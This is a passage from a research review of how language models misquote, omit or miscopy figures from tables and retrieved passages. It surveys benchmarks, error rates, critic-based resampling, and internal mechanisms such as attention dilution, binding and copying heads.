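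A direct test would vary the number of real figures in a prompt while keeping its length, the question and the answer fixed. A brief literature search found no such study, though one may exist. The nearest is probably Yang and colleagues' test of distractor density, but the ages they added were all the same kind of value as the answer, so the test can't separate the effect of the number of figures from the effect of their similarity to the answer.

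Such a test could replace some sentences in a company filing with sentences of the same length that contain figures. In one version the added figures would be revenues for other years, and in another they would have unrelated labels, such as the number of stores or the length of a lease. If shared labels cause most of the harm, as Guo and colleagues' results with renamed variables suggest, the unrelated figures should lower accuracy much less than the revenues do.

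## Miscited and skipped table cells

Every value in a table shares one label with the rest of its row and another with the rest of its column, so the layout itself creates the conditions for interference. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted how often models misquote cells or skip cells they need, in tables far shorter than the text a RAG system usually retrieves. They call both failures data referencing errors. In an incorrect citation, the model quotes a value that is fabricated, misattributed or altered. In an omission, it leaves out something the task requires, such as one team from a list of all teams with more than five wins. A wrong sum based on correctly quoted cells counts as neither.

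In one of their examples, the model was asked which of ten countries in a medal table won the most silver medals. The Soviet Union had 7 gold, 3 silver and 6 bronze. The model copied the silver counts of the other nine countries correctly but gave the Soviet Union 7, its gold count, and named it the winner. The correct answer was Sweden, with 4.

In another example, Qwen3-8B had to count the first-place finishes in a table of 20 cycling results. It skipped the sixteenth row and answered 16 instead of 17. It rechecked the rows several times, once renumbering them from zero, and skipped the same one each time. Yang and colleagues suggest that after a first mistake, a model often relies more on its own text than on the table. If so, longer reasoning won't necessarily correct the mistake.

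### Error rates on short tables

Yang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge to compare each response with the table. The judge initially accepted the incorrect count of 7 silver medals, so they also gave it the correct answer to each question, and it then caught the error. Three annotators checked 100 of the judgments made with the correct answers supplied and found 92.67% of them correct on average.

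The main test used WikiTableQuestions (WTQ), which Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, built from Wikipedia tables with at least 8 rows and 5 columns. The results, in percent:

| Model | Correct answers | Responses with a referencing error | Share of those with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.38 | 5.71 | 38.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.14 | 14.04 | 46.89 |
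| Qwen3-4B | 75.69 | 16.18 | 46.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.32 | 17.56 | 23.85 |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76.10 | 19.29 | 35.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.76 | 35.52 | 32.99 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.47 | 46.04 | 26.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.71 | 46.48 | 30.66 |

The judge was wrong about 7% of the time, so gpt-oss-20b's 5.71% is uncertain. Judging errors can't plausibly explain the 40-point gap between that model and Llama 4 Scout. However, Yang and colleagues ran Scout in a compressed 4-bit version, which may have worsened its results.

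Table-R1-Zero-7B is Qwen2.5-7B after further training on table tasks. The training raised accuracy by almost 33 points, but the share of responses with a referencing error also rose slightly. A model can evidently get much better at answering questions about tables without referring to their contents more accurately. The table's format made little difference. Qwen3-8B's error rate was 14.04% with JSON, 14.34% with Markdown and 17.54% with comma-separated values.

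These errors can occur even in short prompts. *RUST-BENCH* (2025), a test with longer tables, lists WTQ among the benchmarks whose tables mostly stay under 5,000 tokens. By comparison, OpenAI's file search retrieved up to 16,000 tokens of passages by default. Qwen3-8B made even more errors on FinQA, a set of questions about company reports. The text and table for each question together average 688 tokens and never exceed 2,679, according to *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021).

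Models seem to make more errors on larger tables. In *RUST-BENCH*, three models became steadily less accurate as tables grew from 10,000 to 85,000 tokens, though the tables were naturally occurring and may also have differed in difficulty. *MMTU* (2025) used a simpler test that asked models to retrieve one fact planted in a cell of a large table. Accuracy quickly fell below 50% when the table had more than about 25 columns.

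A row's position matters too, at least when a model has to find several rows. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026, *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*) asked models to list every row with faulty data that could affect an answer, and moved those rows around without changing the table's contents. GPT-5 Mini found all of them in 43.9% of cases when they were near the top and in 60.6% when they were near the bottom. Two other models also did better with the rows near the bottom, by about 12 points. All three did worse when the rows were spread out. Spotting faulty data is a different task from quoting a cell, but the result suggests that whether a model overlooks a row depends partly on its position.

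### Why FinQA's higher rate doesn't isolate density

Qwen3-8B made referencing errors in 33.57% of its responses on FinQA, more than twice its rate on WTQ. Financial reports are full of numbers, so this looks like evidence that number density causes errors. The other two models that Yang and colleagues tested on both sets don't show the same increase. The percentages of responses with an error were:

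| Model | WTQ | FinQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.04 | 33.57 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.04 | 43.94 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.48 | 30.69 |

If density were the main cause, it should have raised the rate for all three.

The two sets also differ in ways unrelated to density. FinQA's tables are small, averaging 6.4 rows, and about nine-tenths of the input is prose. Nearly a quarter of the questions need only the prose, and another 14% need both prose and table. FinQA questions require calculations, most often division, and 41% take two or more steps. WTQ has more questions that involve counting rows or finding the largest value. A response that combines figures from prose and tables may contain more citations, and so more chances to get one wrong.

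Part of the difference could also come from the judge. Its published instructions have a slot for the table but no separate one for the surrounding text. If the text wasn't included with the table, the judge may have counted figures correctly quoted from the text as errors. Comparing WTQ and FinQA therefore can't show whether density matters.

### Correct answers that contain a wrong figure

Many responses with a referencing error still reached the right answer. Qwen3-8B's percentages correspond to 610 flawed responses out of 4,344 on WTQ, of which 286 had a correct final answer, and 385 out of 1,147 on FinQA, of which 219 did. Three in ten of its responses with correct FinQA answers contained at least one citation or omission that the judge considered wrong.

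Such errors change the final answer less often on some tasks than on others. On SciTab, where a model has to say whether a claim about a scientific table is true, 65.57% of flawed responses still had a correct answer. In one case, Qwen3-8B compared scores for Turkish–English translation and quoted 0.704 instead of 0.714. The other score was 0.763, so the conclusion didn't change. The 0.704 is the value in the next column, for Chinese–English, and another score in the same part of the response, 0.744, also belongs to that column. The model therefore probably misread the column rather than miscopied a digit.

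The final answer can thus hide a mistake that matters to someone who reuses the figures in the explanation. Referencing errors and wrong answers are also less closely linked than the error rates suggest. On WTQ, Qwen3-8B answered correctly in 46.9% of responses with a referencing error and about 82% of those without one. On FinQA, the figures were 56.9% and about 66%. These gaps don't measure how much harm the errors do, because harder questions probably cause both more misquotations and more mistakes of other kinds.

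### Instructions, filtering and resampling

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be more careful. Yang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to use only the table, not to omit, miscite or invent anything, and to make sure every value matched. The error rate on WTQ fell from 14.04% to 12.50%, or about 67 fewer flawed responses out of 4,344. Accuracy rose by 0.37 points.

They then used the judge as a critic to influence which responses the system kept. In the filtering version, the answering model wrote eight responses to each question and the critic kept those with the fewest referencing errors. On WTQ, this raised average response accuracy from 77.55% to 79.65% for Qwen3-8B and from 49.60% to 58.43% for Distill-Qwen-7B.

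A system that can generate eight responses could also just take the most common answer. Yang and colleagues compared this majority voting with filtering by a critic, on questions where some of the eight responses had a referencing error and others didn't. For Qwen3-8B on WTQ, the average response was right 64.59% of the time. Filtering raised this to 70.44%, majority voting without a critic raised it to 70.84%, and voting among the filtered responses raised it to 73.49%. Adding the critic to voting gained 2.65 points here, and between 0.6 and 9.1 points across three models and three sets of questions.

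Resampling avoids writing eight complete responses. The program divides a long response wherever the model writes "Wait", which reasoning models often do before reconsidering. If the critic finds a referencing error in a segment, the model writes that segment again, up to a limit of eight tries, and then continues. This can stop an early mistake from spreading to later steps, as happened with the missing cycling result. Accuracy over all questions, in percent, with two different critics:

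| Model and questions | No critic | Claude, given the correct answer | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WTQ | 77.14 | 78.94 | 78.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, TableBench | 77.48 | 79.31 | 78.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 63.21 | 63.64 | 63.47 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, WTQ | 49.47 | 55.99 | 54.01 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, TableBench | 54.77 | 66.73 | 61.66 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, FinQA | 46.90 | 49.52 | 50.04 |
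| Llama 4 Scout, WTQ | 55.71 | 61.92 | 58.45 |
| Llama 4 Scout, TableBench | 54.56 | 57.20 | 56.39 |
| Llama 4 Scout, FinQA | 58.94 | 59.72 | 59.46 |

The largest gain, 11.96 points, came from a weak model on the 493 questions that Yang and colleagues took from TableBench, another table question set. Qwen3-8B gained 0.43 points on FinQA, or five more correct answers out of 1,147, even though a third of its responses had contained an error. This fits the weak link between referencing errors and wrong answers on FinQA.

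Yang and colleagues rightly treat Claude's gains as an upper bound, because Claude knew the correct answer and a company asking the question would not. Claude was told to judge only the use of the table, but knowing the answer made it more suspicious of responses that were heading for a wrong one.

### A small critic without the answer

For ordinary use, Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter critic that is given the table, the question and a segment of the response, but not the answer. They trained it first on 2,000 segments labelled by Claude, then on another 5,712 with a reward for each correct verdict.

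They scored it by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged segments that really contain an error, and recall is the share of segments with an error that the critic flags. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A critic with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 72%, a little below their ordinary average of 75%, because the formula gives more weight to the weaker measure.

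The trained critic reached an average F1 of 78.2%, compared with 69.5% for the same model before training. Half of the 3,600 test segments contained an error, so a critic that flagged every segment would have had 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7%. The untrained model was barely better than that. The trained critic is more useful, but many of its alarms would be false in practice, where most segments are sound. If its precision and recall were both 78% on the balanced test, and only a tenth of segments in practice contained errors, about seven in ten of its alarms would be false. In resampling, a false alarm mainly adds time, since the model rewrites a sound segment. False alarms would be a bigger problem in a system that showed warnings to users.

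With this critic, Qwen3-8B's error rate on WTQ fell from 14.04% to 10.08%, a larger drop than the instruction produced, and Distill-Qwen-7B's fell from 46.04% to 30.59%. On FinQA, Qwen3-8B still had errors in 31.21% of its responses. The small critic also improved Distill-Qwen-7B on FinQA slightly more than Claude did, which could not happen if Claude's results were a strict upper bound, but the difference is only about six questions and is probably due to chance.

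Yang and colleagues also trained a critic on errors that a program had planted by swapping values between rows or columns and deleting rows. The critic did well on the kind of responses it was trained on but did worse on FinQA and on Llama 4 Scout's responses. Real errors apparently differ from planted ones in ways that affect a critic's performance. Figures copied straight from a table can also be checked without a model.

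### Filling in the blanks in annual reports

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find the right figure in a financial report when no question names it. They took sentences from the annual reports of 453 large US companies and blanked out one number at a time. The model had to restore the number using the report's tables (19 on average) and the neighbouring sentences. The tables and text averaged under 13,000 characters, so these prompts were also fairly short.

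Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% of the 2,406 numbers correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9%, GPT-4.1 89.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 37.0%. Of the numbers that stood in a single cell and needed no calculation, Claude restored 97.0% correctly and Llama 34.7%.

Many of Llama's errors were in scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting these alone would have raised its score to 57.7%. In financial tables the word "millions" often appears once in a heading, so a model can copy the right cell and still report a figure a million times too small. But some of these errors may reflect how the model formatted its answers. On a separate set of 300 numbers selected by people from the same kind of document, Llama gave the right unit (such as a dollar or percent sign) 95.3% of the time, compared with 42.5% on the main set.

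Zhang and colleagues also report that leading models failed on 10% to 20% of the most complex calculations. The main set has only ten of these, so Gemini failed one and Claude failed two. In the smaller set, Claude got five of the eight such questions wrong. Both samples are too small for a reliable rate.

In one hard case, the error resembled an omission. A fund had bought 90% of a venture that paid $62.1 million for a shopping center, and the models had to fill in the price the fund paid, which was $20.2 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. They ignored the mortgage, which they could have worked out from two cells in the table. Gemini subtracted the mortgage first and got the right answer. GPT-4.1 and Claude quoted their figures correctly, so a check of the cited figures would not have caught the error.

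The selection of blanks probably makes *FAITH* easier than real work. Zhang and colleagues kept a number only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that the tables supported it, which removes cases that confuse leading models. But when people checked 287 numbers that had passed this filter, they found 11 that could not be answered. If the main set has a similar share, about 4% of its blanks have no answer in the tables, and Claude's 95.6% is close to the best possible score. Zhang and colleagues left the effect of table size and the number of tables to future work.

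### Knowing the concept and missing the values

Omissions are harder to notice than wrong figures, and newer models still make them often. In *Recognition Is Not Grounding*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test from the 2025 annual reports of 90 companies, a third each in English, French and Greek. The companies had already tagged their figures with standard accounting concepts such as revenue, and these tags served as the answer key.

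Each item combined excerpts from three companies, each in a different language. In one task, the researchers marked all the figures for a concept and asked models to choose the concept from four options. In the other, they named the concept and asked for every matching figure. On average, about 8 of 41 figures matched. They told the models that several figures might qualify, including those for the previous year.

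Eight leading models chose the right concept 97.3% to 99.4% of the time. But in 26.6% to 41.9% of the items where a model had recognized the concept, it missed at least one of the figures, even though prompts averaged only 1,200 tokens. Qian and colleagues give the example of an invented French company whose revenue was €280 million this year and €250 million last year. If an answer gives only the €280 million, a reader can't calculate growth from it.

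The top of that range, 41.9%, overstates the problem because it comes from Qwen3.8 27B, which used up its output allowance on 34% of the selection tasks and received no credit for them. Among the six models that nearly always finished, the rate ranged from 26.6% for Qwen3.5 122B to 38.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The companies' own models also ran with reasoning switched off and might have missed fewer figures with it on.

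The contrast between the two tasks is partly due to their design, because choosing among four options is easier than finding every member of a set. A simple rule that matched words in the options to words in the English excerpts scored 70.2% on recognition. In each language, at least 88.5% of the figures the models chose belonged to the concept, so the models omitted correct figures more often than they chose wrong ones.

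These omissions seem to be clustered. GPT-5.6 Luna found about 82% of the figures. If it had missed each one independently, it would have missed at least one in nearly four-fifths of the items, but it did so in only 29.0%. In those items, it probably left out whole groups of figures, such as a column for an earlier year or a business segment. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed something in 27.7% of recognized items with three to six matching figures and in 46.3% of those with seven or more. Qian and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of figures, since items with more matches may also have more complicated tables.

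## How the model ties a figure to its label and copies it

To answer a question about revenue in 2024, a model has to find the right label, pick the value that belongs to it and reproduce the digits. The experiments covered so far tested these steps by changing the prompt and counting wrong answers. With open-weight models, researchers can also study the model's internal state. Comparing internal measurements with errors can show only a correlation, but if changing the internal state also changes the answer, that is evidence of a cause. Most of this work uses small models and tests words instead of figures, so applying it to financial tables requires some extrapolation.

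### Attention and its dilution

Language models use information from their prompts through attention. Before producing a token, the model scores each earlier token for relevance. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The model then blends information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their shares. Each layer contains many attention heads, which score the tokens separately and in parallel.

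Because the shares add up to 100%, every extra token takes something from the others. Suppose that one relevant token scores D points above n equally irrelevant ones. Its share is then

share = e^D / (e^D + n).

With D = 5, e^D is about 148. The last column gives the lead the relevant token would need to keep a 60% share.

| Irrelevant tokens (n) | Share with D = 5 | D needed for 60% |
|---|---|---|
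| 100 | 60% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 9.6 |

*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. To guarantee a fixed share in the worst case, the lead must grow with the logarithm of the prompt's length, which means 2.3 points for every tenfold increase.

A token that scores close to the relevant one lowers the relevant token's share far more than an irrelevant token does. If it scores equally high, it adds 148 to the denominator, as much as 148 irrelevant tokens. With n = 100, this cuts the relevant token's share from 60% to 37%.

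The calculation is simplified. Real filler tokens get different scores, and thousands of very low-scoring ones may take almost no attention. D isn't fixed at 5 either, because a model can learn to sharpen its scores so that relevant tokens stand out more. Even when one head gives relevant tokens only a small share of its attention, other heads and later layers may still pick up the information. The formula also ignores attention sinks, the first few tokens of a prompt, which absorb attention when nothing else is strongly relevant (*FocuSFT*, 2026).

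### Attention to a four-digit code

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) measured attention in five models with 0.5 billion to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt stated a four-digit secret code for a common noun, such as 4821 for "river", and ended with a request for the code. Liu surrounded the statement with random numbers, random words, one repeated sentence or similar statements about codes, keeping the length the same.

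Random numbers barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5 1.5B stayed at 96% or above with up to 32,000 tokens of any of the three neutral fillers. This comes close to a fixed-length test of number density, and it suggests that numbers alone aren't the problem. But the random numbers had no labels, unlike almost every number in a filing. Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave the same noun a different code, which is consistent with the interference other researchers found.

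Liu also recorded the share of attention that eight heads gave to the correct statement. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right code lost, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%. These trials covered only 512 to 2,048 tokens, a range too narrow for length to have much effect, but attention also predicted the loss much better than length did in two models tested at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the right code lost almost no probability until the share fell to about 35%, after which the loss grew quickly.

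Part of this correlation comes from the task itself. When a prompt gives two codes for "river", nothing shows which one Liu counts as correct. A perfect reader would split its attention and its answer evenly between them, so attention to the correct code and the probability of giving it would fall together. The models did worse. With one rival code in 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5 1.5B typically gave the right code about a quarter of its original probability, whereas an even split would have left half. In prompts without a rival code, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation. Liu didn't test whether changing the attention changed the answers, and describes the evidence as predictive rather than causal.

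The same study weakens part of the case that length alone hurts. In Du and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell even when the filler was masked. Dilution can't explain that loss, because masked tokens receive no attention. In Liu's code task, masking 32,000 tokens of random numbers lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same numbers visible didn't lower it at all. The loss may have come from the long gap that masking leaves in the position numbers, which doesn't occur in training. The spaces that Du and colleagues used as filler also seem unusually harmful. On exam questions, the model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of spaces. Liu didn't test longer visible filler on exam questions, so length may still hurt reasoning.

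### Experiments that change the attention

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence for dilution. They trained BlockSearch, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, to read thousands of short documents at once and name the one that answers a question. Its accuracy on HotpotQA questions fell from 97.0% with 500 documents to 0.5% with 10,000. On another set of questions, the right document's contribution to one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 over the same range.

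When the model kept only the 256 highest-scoring documents at a middle layer and hid the rest from later layers, its accuracy on HotpotQA with 10,000 documents rose from 0.5% to 78.5%. A version of the model that sharpens its scores as the number of documents grows reached 56.8%. The right document was in the input throughout, so competition for attention must have caused most of the drop in accuracy.

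Dilution doesn't explain the whole drop. An embedding search built from the same base model compares each document with the question separately, so dilution can't affect it. Its accuracy still fell from 99.0% to 79.5%, presumably because a larger collection holds more documents that resemble the right one. BlockSearch is also a small model trained for one task, and 10,000 documents is far more than a typical RAG prompt contains.

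For each long prompt, Bansal and colleagues briefly retrained only the part of the model that determines what its attention looks for. This raised Qwen3 4B's average score by 12.6 points on a selection of tasks from LongBench-v2, a test of long prompts. Having the model write out more reasoning helped less with the same amount of computation. They argue that a model can't recover a fact through more reasoning if it gives that fact almost no attention while writing.

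Studies of attention in tables have so far observed it without changing it. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B was asked which nation won the most gold medals, and a middle layer concentrated its attention on the cell "China" and the column heading "Gold". *From Table to Cell* (2026) shows a Qwen model spreading its attention over irrelevant rows instead. Testing whether such spreading causes models to cite the wrong cell would require changing the attention and checking the answer.

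### Position, paired word and pointer

When a prompt contains several labels and values, the model must find the right part of the prompt and then link each value to its label. Researchers call this second step binding. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) identified three ways models retrieve a linked item. A model can use the position of the item's group in the list, the word paired with the item, or a direct pointer to the item itself.

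To tell these apart, they swapped internal states between prompts. In their example, the first prompt pairs four people with what they love, in the order Ann and ale, Joe and jam, Pete and pie, Tim and tea. It asks what Tim loves. The second prompt has the order Joe and ale, Ann and pie, Pete and jam, Tim and tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers ran the second prompt and copied the model's internal state at the last token, just before it looked up the answer. They pasted this state into a run of the first prompt. The new answer depends on what the state contained:

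| Information in the pasted state | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Position (the second pair) | jam |
| Paired word (Ann) | ale |
| Pointer to the item (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |

Only the internal state changed between the two runs of the first prompt, so a changed answer is causal evidence.

Models need the pointer because they read from left to right. If the question is who loves tea, the answer "Tim" came before "tea", so the model's internal state at "Tim" can't contain "tea". To check that the pasted state held a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which the first prompt doesn't contain. The pasted state no longer produced the second prompt's answer, but a state taken one layer later, after the model had looked up the answer, did produce "cod".

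Earlier studies found that position explained retrieval well with two or three groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used up to 20 groups and tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Position still dominated for the first and last groups. In the middle of a list of 20, it explained only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's behaviour, and the paired word and the pointer mattered more. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the position in the pasted state, so the positional signal had spread to neighbouring groups.

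The researchers also built a simple formula that combines the three signals. Its predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to Gemma's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula based on position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all 20 groups as equally likely.

A list of 20 groups is also longer than a list of three, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with neutral sentences to the same length. The pattern hardly changed, so the number of groups mattered more than the number of tokens. With much more padding, up to 10,000 tokens, the paired word lost influence and the positional signal became even less precise.

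### From a neighbouring group to a neighbouring row

A similar spread in a financial table could lead the model to copy a real figure from an adjacent row. Suppose a table lists revenue for 20 business units and a user asks about the eleventh. If the unit's name gives only a weak signal, the model has to rely more on position, which may point to rows 10 and 12 almost as strongly as to row 11.

This is an inference from tests on words such as names, drinks and musical instruments. The 20% comes from swaps that deliberately made the three signals point to different items, so it is not an error rate. In an ordinary prompt, the signals point to the same item. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made two of the signals agree on an item, Gemma consistently gave that item.

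The tested lists never repeated an item, but financial statements often repeat labels. If "revenue" appears once for each of five years, or "total" closes every section, the label alone can't identify one value. The model seems most likely to copy a figure from a neighbouring row when labels repeat, because it must rely more on position. Running the same swaps on a table of figures, with and without repeated labels, would test this.

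### Copying by token and by meaning

After finding the value, the model has to write it out. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies two sets of attention heads that copy text from the prompt. One set copies verbatim by finding an earlier occurrence of what the model has just written and making the token that followed it more likely. The other set copies the meaning of a whole word or name, and this also works when the output is in another language.

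Feucht and colleagues disabled each set of heads in turn by replacing its output with an average, so this evidence is also causal. Without the verbatim heads, Llama 2 7B could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Without the meaning heads, it got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy. It could copy English words with either set disabled. Two of the other three models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia 6.9B were less clear.

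With 32 verbatim heads disabled, Llama 2 paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy, and Llama 3 8B rewrote a four-line Python loop as an equivalent single line. A paraphrase can preserve the meaning of a sentence, but a figure has to be copied exactly to stay correct.

An arbitrary number is more like a string of random tokens than like a word. A model can replace "revenue rose" with "sales increased" and keep the meaning, but it cannot work out the digits 457 from anything else about a company's revenue. If verbatim copying failed, the meaning heads might still convey that the answer is an amount in the hundreds of millions, and the model could produce a plausible wrong figure. Familiar numbers, such as 100 or the current year, may be less vulnerable. Feucht and colleagues did not test numbers, and because they switched the verbatim heads off, their experiment does not show whether long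 or crowded prompts weaken those heads. Software that forces an exact copy would prevent copying errors, but the model could still choose the wrong value to copy.

Models also seem to retain numbers they don't need. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) describes sets of questions that differ only in the last digit of one number. The model Ouro kept an internal trace of this digit even when the number was in an irrelevant sentence about park benches. Changing the irrelevant number changed the first token of the answer in at most 2.6% of the sets, and the study did not test whether the trace causes errors.

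### How digits become tokens

Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that Qwen models and early Llama models use a separate token for each digit. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open-weight models have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits. The figure 457 is three tokens for Qwen and one for Llama 3. With tokens of up to three digits, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7 if the tokenizer groups digits from the left, and 1, 234 and 567 if it groups them from the right, which matches how people read thousands and millions.

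The known effects of how numbers are split into tokens concern arithmetic. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic on large numbers by 33%, although models otherwise tolerated unusual splits surprisingly well. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) found that, in small models trained only to add three-digit numbers, how the output numbers were split mattered more than how the input numbers were split.

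None of this shows which method is better for copying. Llama 3 can turn 457 into 475 with one wrong token, while Qwen would need two, but Qwen has to get three tokens right in a row. Copying digit by digit might also be risky in a prompt full of numbers. After the model writes "45", a verbatim head attends to what followed "45" earlier, and the prompt may contain 452 and 459 as well as 457. Heads that also take the preceding label into account would avoid this mistake. Mixing digits from different numbers in this way would be one way for dense figures to cause errors, but this is only a hypothesis. Liu's study included models of both kinds but compared losses only within each model, so it can't show which method copies better.

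### A signal for unsupported numbers

In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) looked for signs inside a model that its answer departs from the retrieved passages. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Their detector, RAGLens, uses the features that best predict which RAGTruth answers human annotators marked as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated and one sound answer by Llama 2 7B, it gives the hallucinated one a higher risk score about 84% of the time. Yu and colleagues found that the annotators had missed many errors, so some of the detector's apparent false alarms may be correct.

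One feature in Llama 3.1 8B, number 37877, activates on precise numbers that the passages don't support. In one example, the answer put the soft-ball stage of candy making at 245–250°F, which the passages gave for the next stage, firm-ball. They gave 235–240°F for the soft-ball stage.

Xiong and colleagues then edited the passages but left the answer unchanged. When the edited text gave 245–250°F for the soft-ball stage, the feature became much less active. It also became less active when they removed the passages, so it seems to respond to a mismatch with the supplied text rather than to every unsupported number. In another example, a news story said that eligibility for a military medal had been renewed from January 1, without giving a year, and the answer added 2021. The feature stayed active when the researchers edited the story to say 2023 and became less active when they edited it to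 say 2021.

These edits show that the passages affect the feature, but not that the feature affects the answer. Xiong and colleagues tested the second link on a different feature, number 22790, which activates just before unsupported ages and dates. They had the model continue a sentence that ended in "at the age of" when the context gave no age. With the feature set to zero or below, the model gave an age of 25 or 30. With the feature turned up strongly, it wrote "an unspecified age", so the feature appears to act as a warning. This is causal evidence, but it comes from a few selected cases, and the edits for feature 37877 cover only three answers.

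Turning features up wouldn't work as a general remedy, because some of them activate only after the model has written the wrong figure. The researchers instead showed Llama 2 7B which parts of its answers RAGLens had flagged and asked it to revise them. Human annotators found hallucinations in 32 of the 45 original answers and 25 of the revised ones.

### Relevant and look-alike passages inside the model

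Yeh and Li studied how whole passages change a model's internal state in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026). They gave three large open-weight models general-knowledge questions with a relevant passage, a distracting passage (on the subject but unhelpful), a random passage or no passage. They compared the models' internal states at the last token of the prompt, from which the model begins its answer.

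Random passages shifted this state the most, and large shifts usually went with abstention. Relevant passages left it close to where it was without any passage. The results for Gemma 3 27B, on questions that it could answer without help, show how differently it treated the three kinds of passage. Figures are percentages of answers:

| Passage supplied | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
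| Relevant | 90.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Distracting | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 |
| Random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 |

The distracting passages produced by far the most wrong answers. The random ones caused almost none, but they stopped the model from answering questions it could otherwise answer. Much of this effect comes from training models to follow instructions. Before that training, Gemma still answered 89.4% of these questions correctly with a random passage, and its internal state hardly shifted.

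Llama 4's internal states may explain why look-alike passages are harder to reject. By layer 23, the model's state with a random passage was clearly different from its state with a relevant or distracting one. The states for relevant and distracting passages overlapped until about layer 35 and were still not fully separate at the end. If the same holds for financial statements, a model may easily dismiss a text on another subject but have trouble telling one year's statement from the next. That too is an inference, because the questions did not test figures or years.

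Yeh and Li controlled which passage each model received, so the passages did cause the shifts. They never altered the internal state itself, so the link between a large shift and abstention is a correlation. They interpret the small shift with relevant passages as a sign that late layers favour what the model learned in training. A simpler possible explanation is that the model is usually about to answer when it has a relevant passage or no passage, and about to decline when it has a random one. That could be enough to make the internal states in the first two cases look alike.

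When a prompt mixed one relevant passage with other passages, the relevant one kept the model's internal state close to what it was with that passage alone. But on questions that Gemma couldn't answer without retrieved passages, accuracy fell from 65.2% with only the relevant passage to 60.2% with three random passages added and 57.1% with three distracting ones.

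## Sending fewer and better-chosen passages

If look-alike passages and competing values cause wrong figures, a designer can try sending the model fewer passages. But a smaller k also makes it more likely that the passage with the answer is missing. Suppose, in an invented example, that raising k from 5 to 20 lifts the chance of having the right passage from 70% to 85%, while the model's accuracy when it has that passage drops from 90% to 75%. If the model is never right without the passage, 1,000 questions turn out like this:

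| Outcome | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage present, correct answer | 630 | 638 |
| Right passage present, wrong answer | 70 | 212 |
| Right passage missing | 300 | 150 |

Accuracy is almost the same at k = 5 (63%) and k = 20 (64%), but the kind of error changes. A model that abstains whenever the passage is missing gives 70 wrong answers at k = 5 and 212 at k = 20. A model that never abstains gives 370 at k = 5 and 362 at k = 20. The smaller k is therefore much safer for a model that abstains reliably, but makes almost no difference for one that always answers.

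### Where accuracy peaks

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, gave four models an increasing number of passages for questions that people had typed into a search engine. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off or fell sharply with the embedding search E5, whereas it mostly kept rising or fell slightly with the keyword search BM25. Yet E5 was better at finding relevant passages. Its top 40 included at least one for 90% of questions, compared with 73% for BM25.

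A good search ranks the right passage near the top, so retrieving more passages (a larger k) mostly adds distractors. The distractors from a good search are also more misleading. Jin and colleagues tested prompts that contained one right passage and a growing number of wrong ones from different searches. Wrong passages retrieved with E5 did more harm than those retrieved with BM25 or drawn at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with retrieved ones.

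*LongRAG* (2024) describes a similar decline. Answers got much worse with 200 short passages, even though the search found the needed text for 91% of questions. The answers improved or held steady with up to eight much longer passages.

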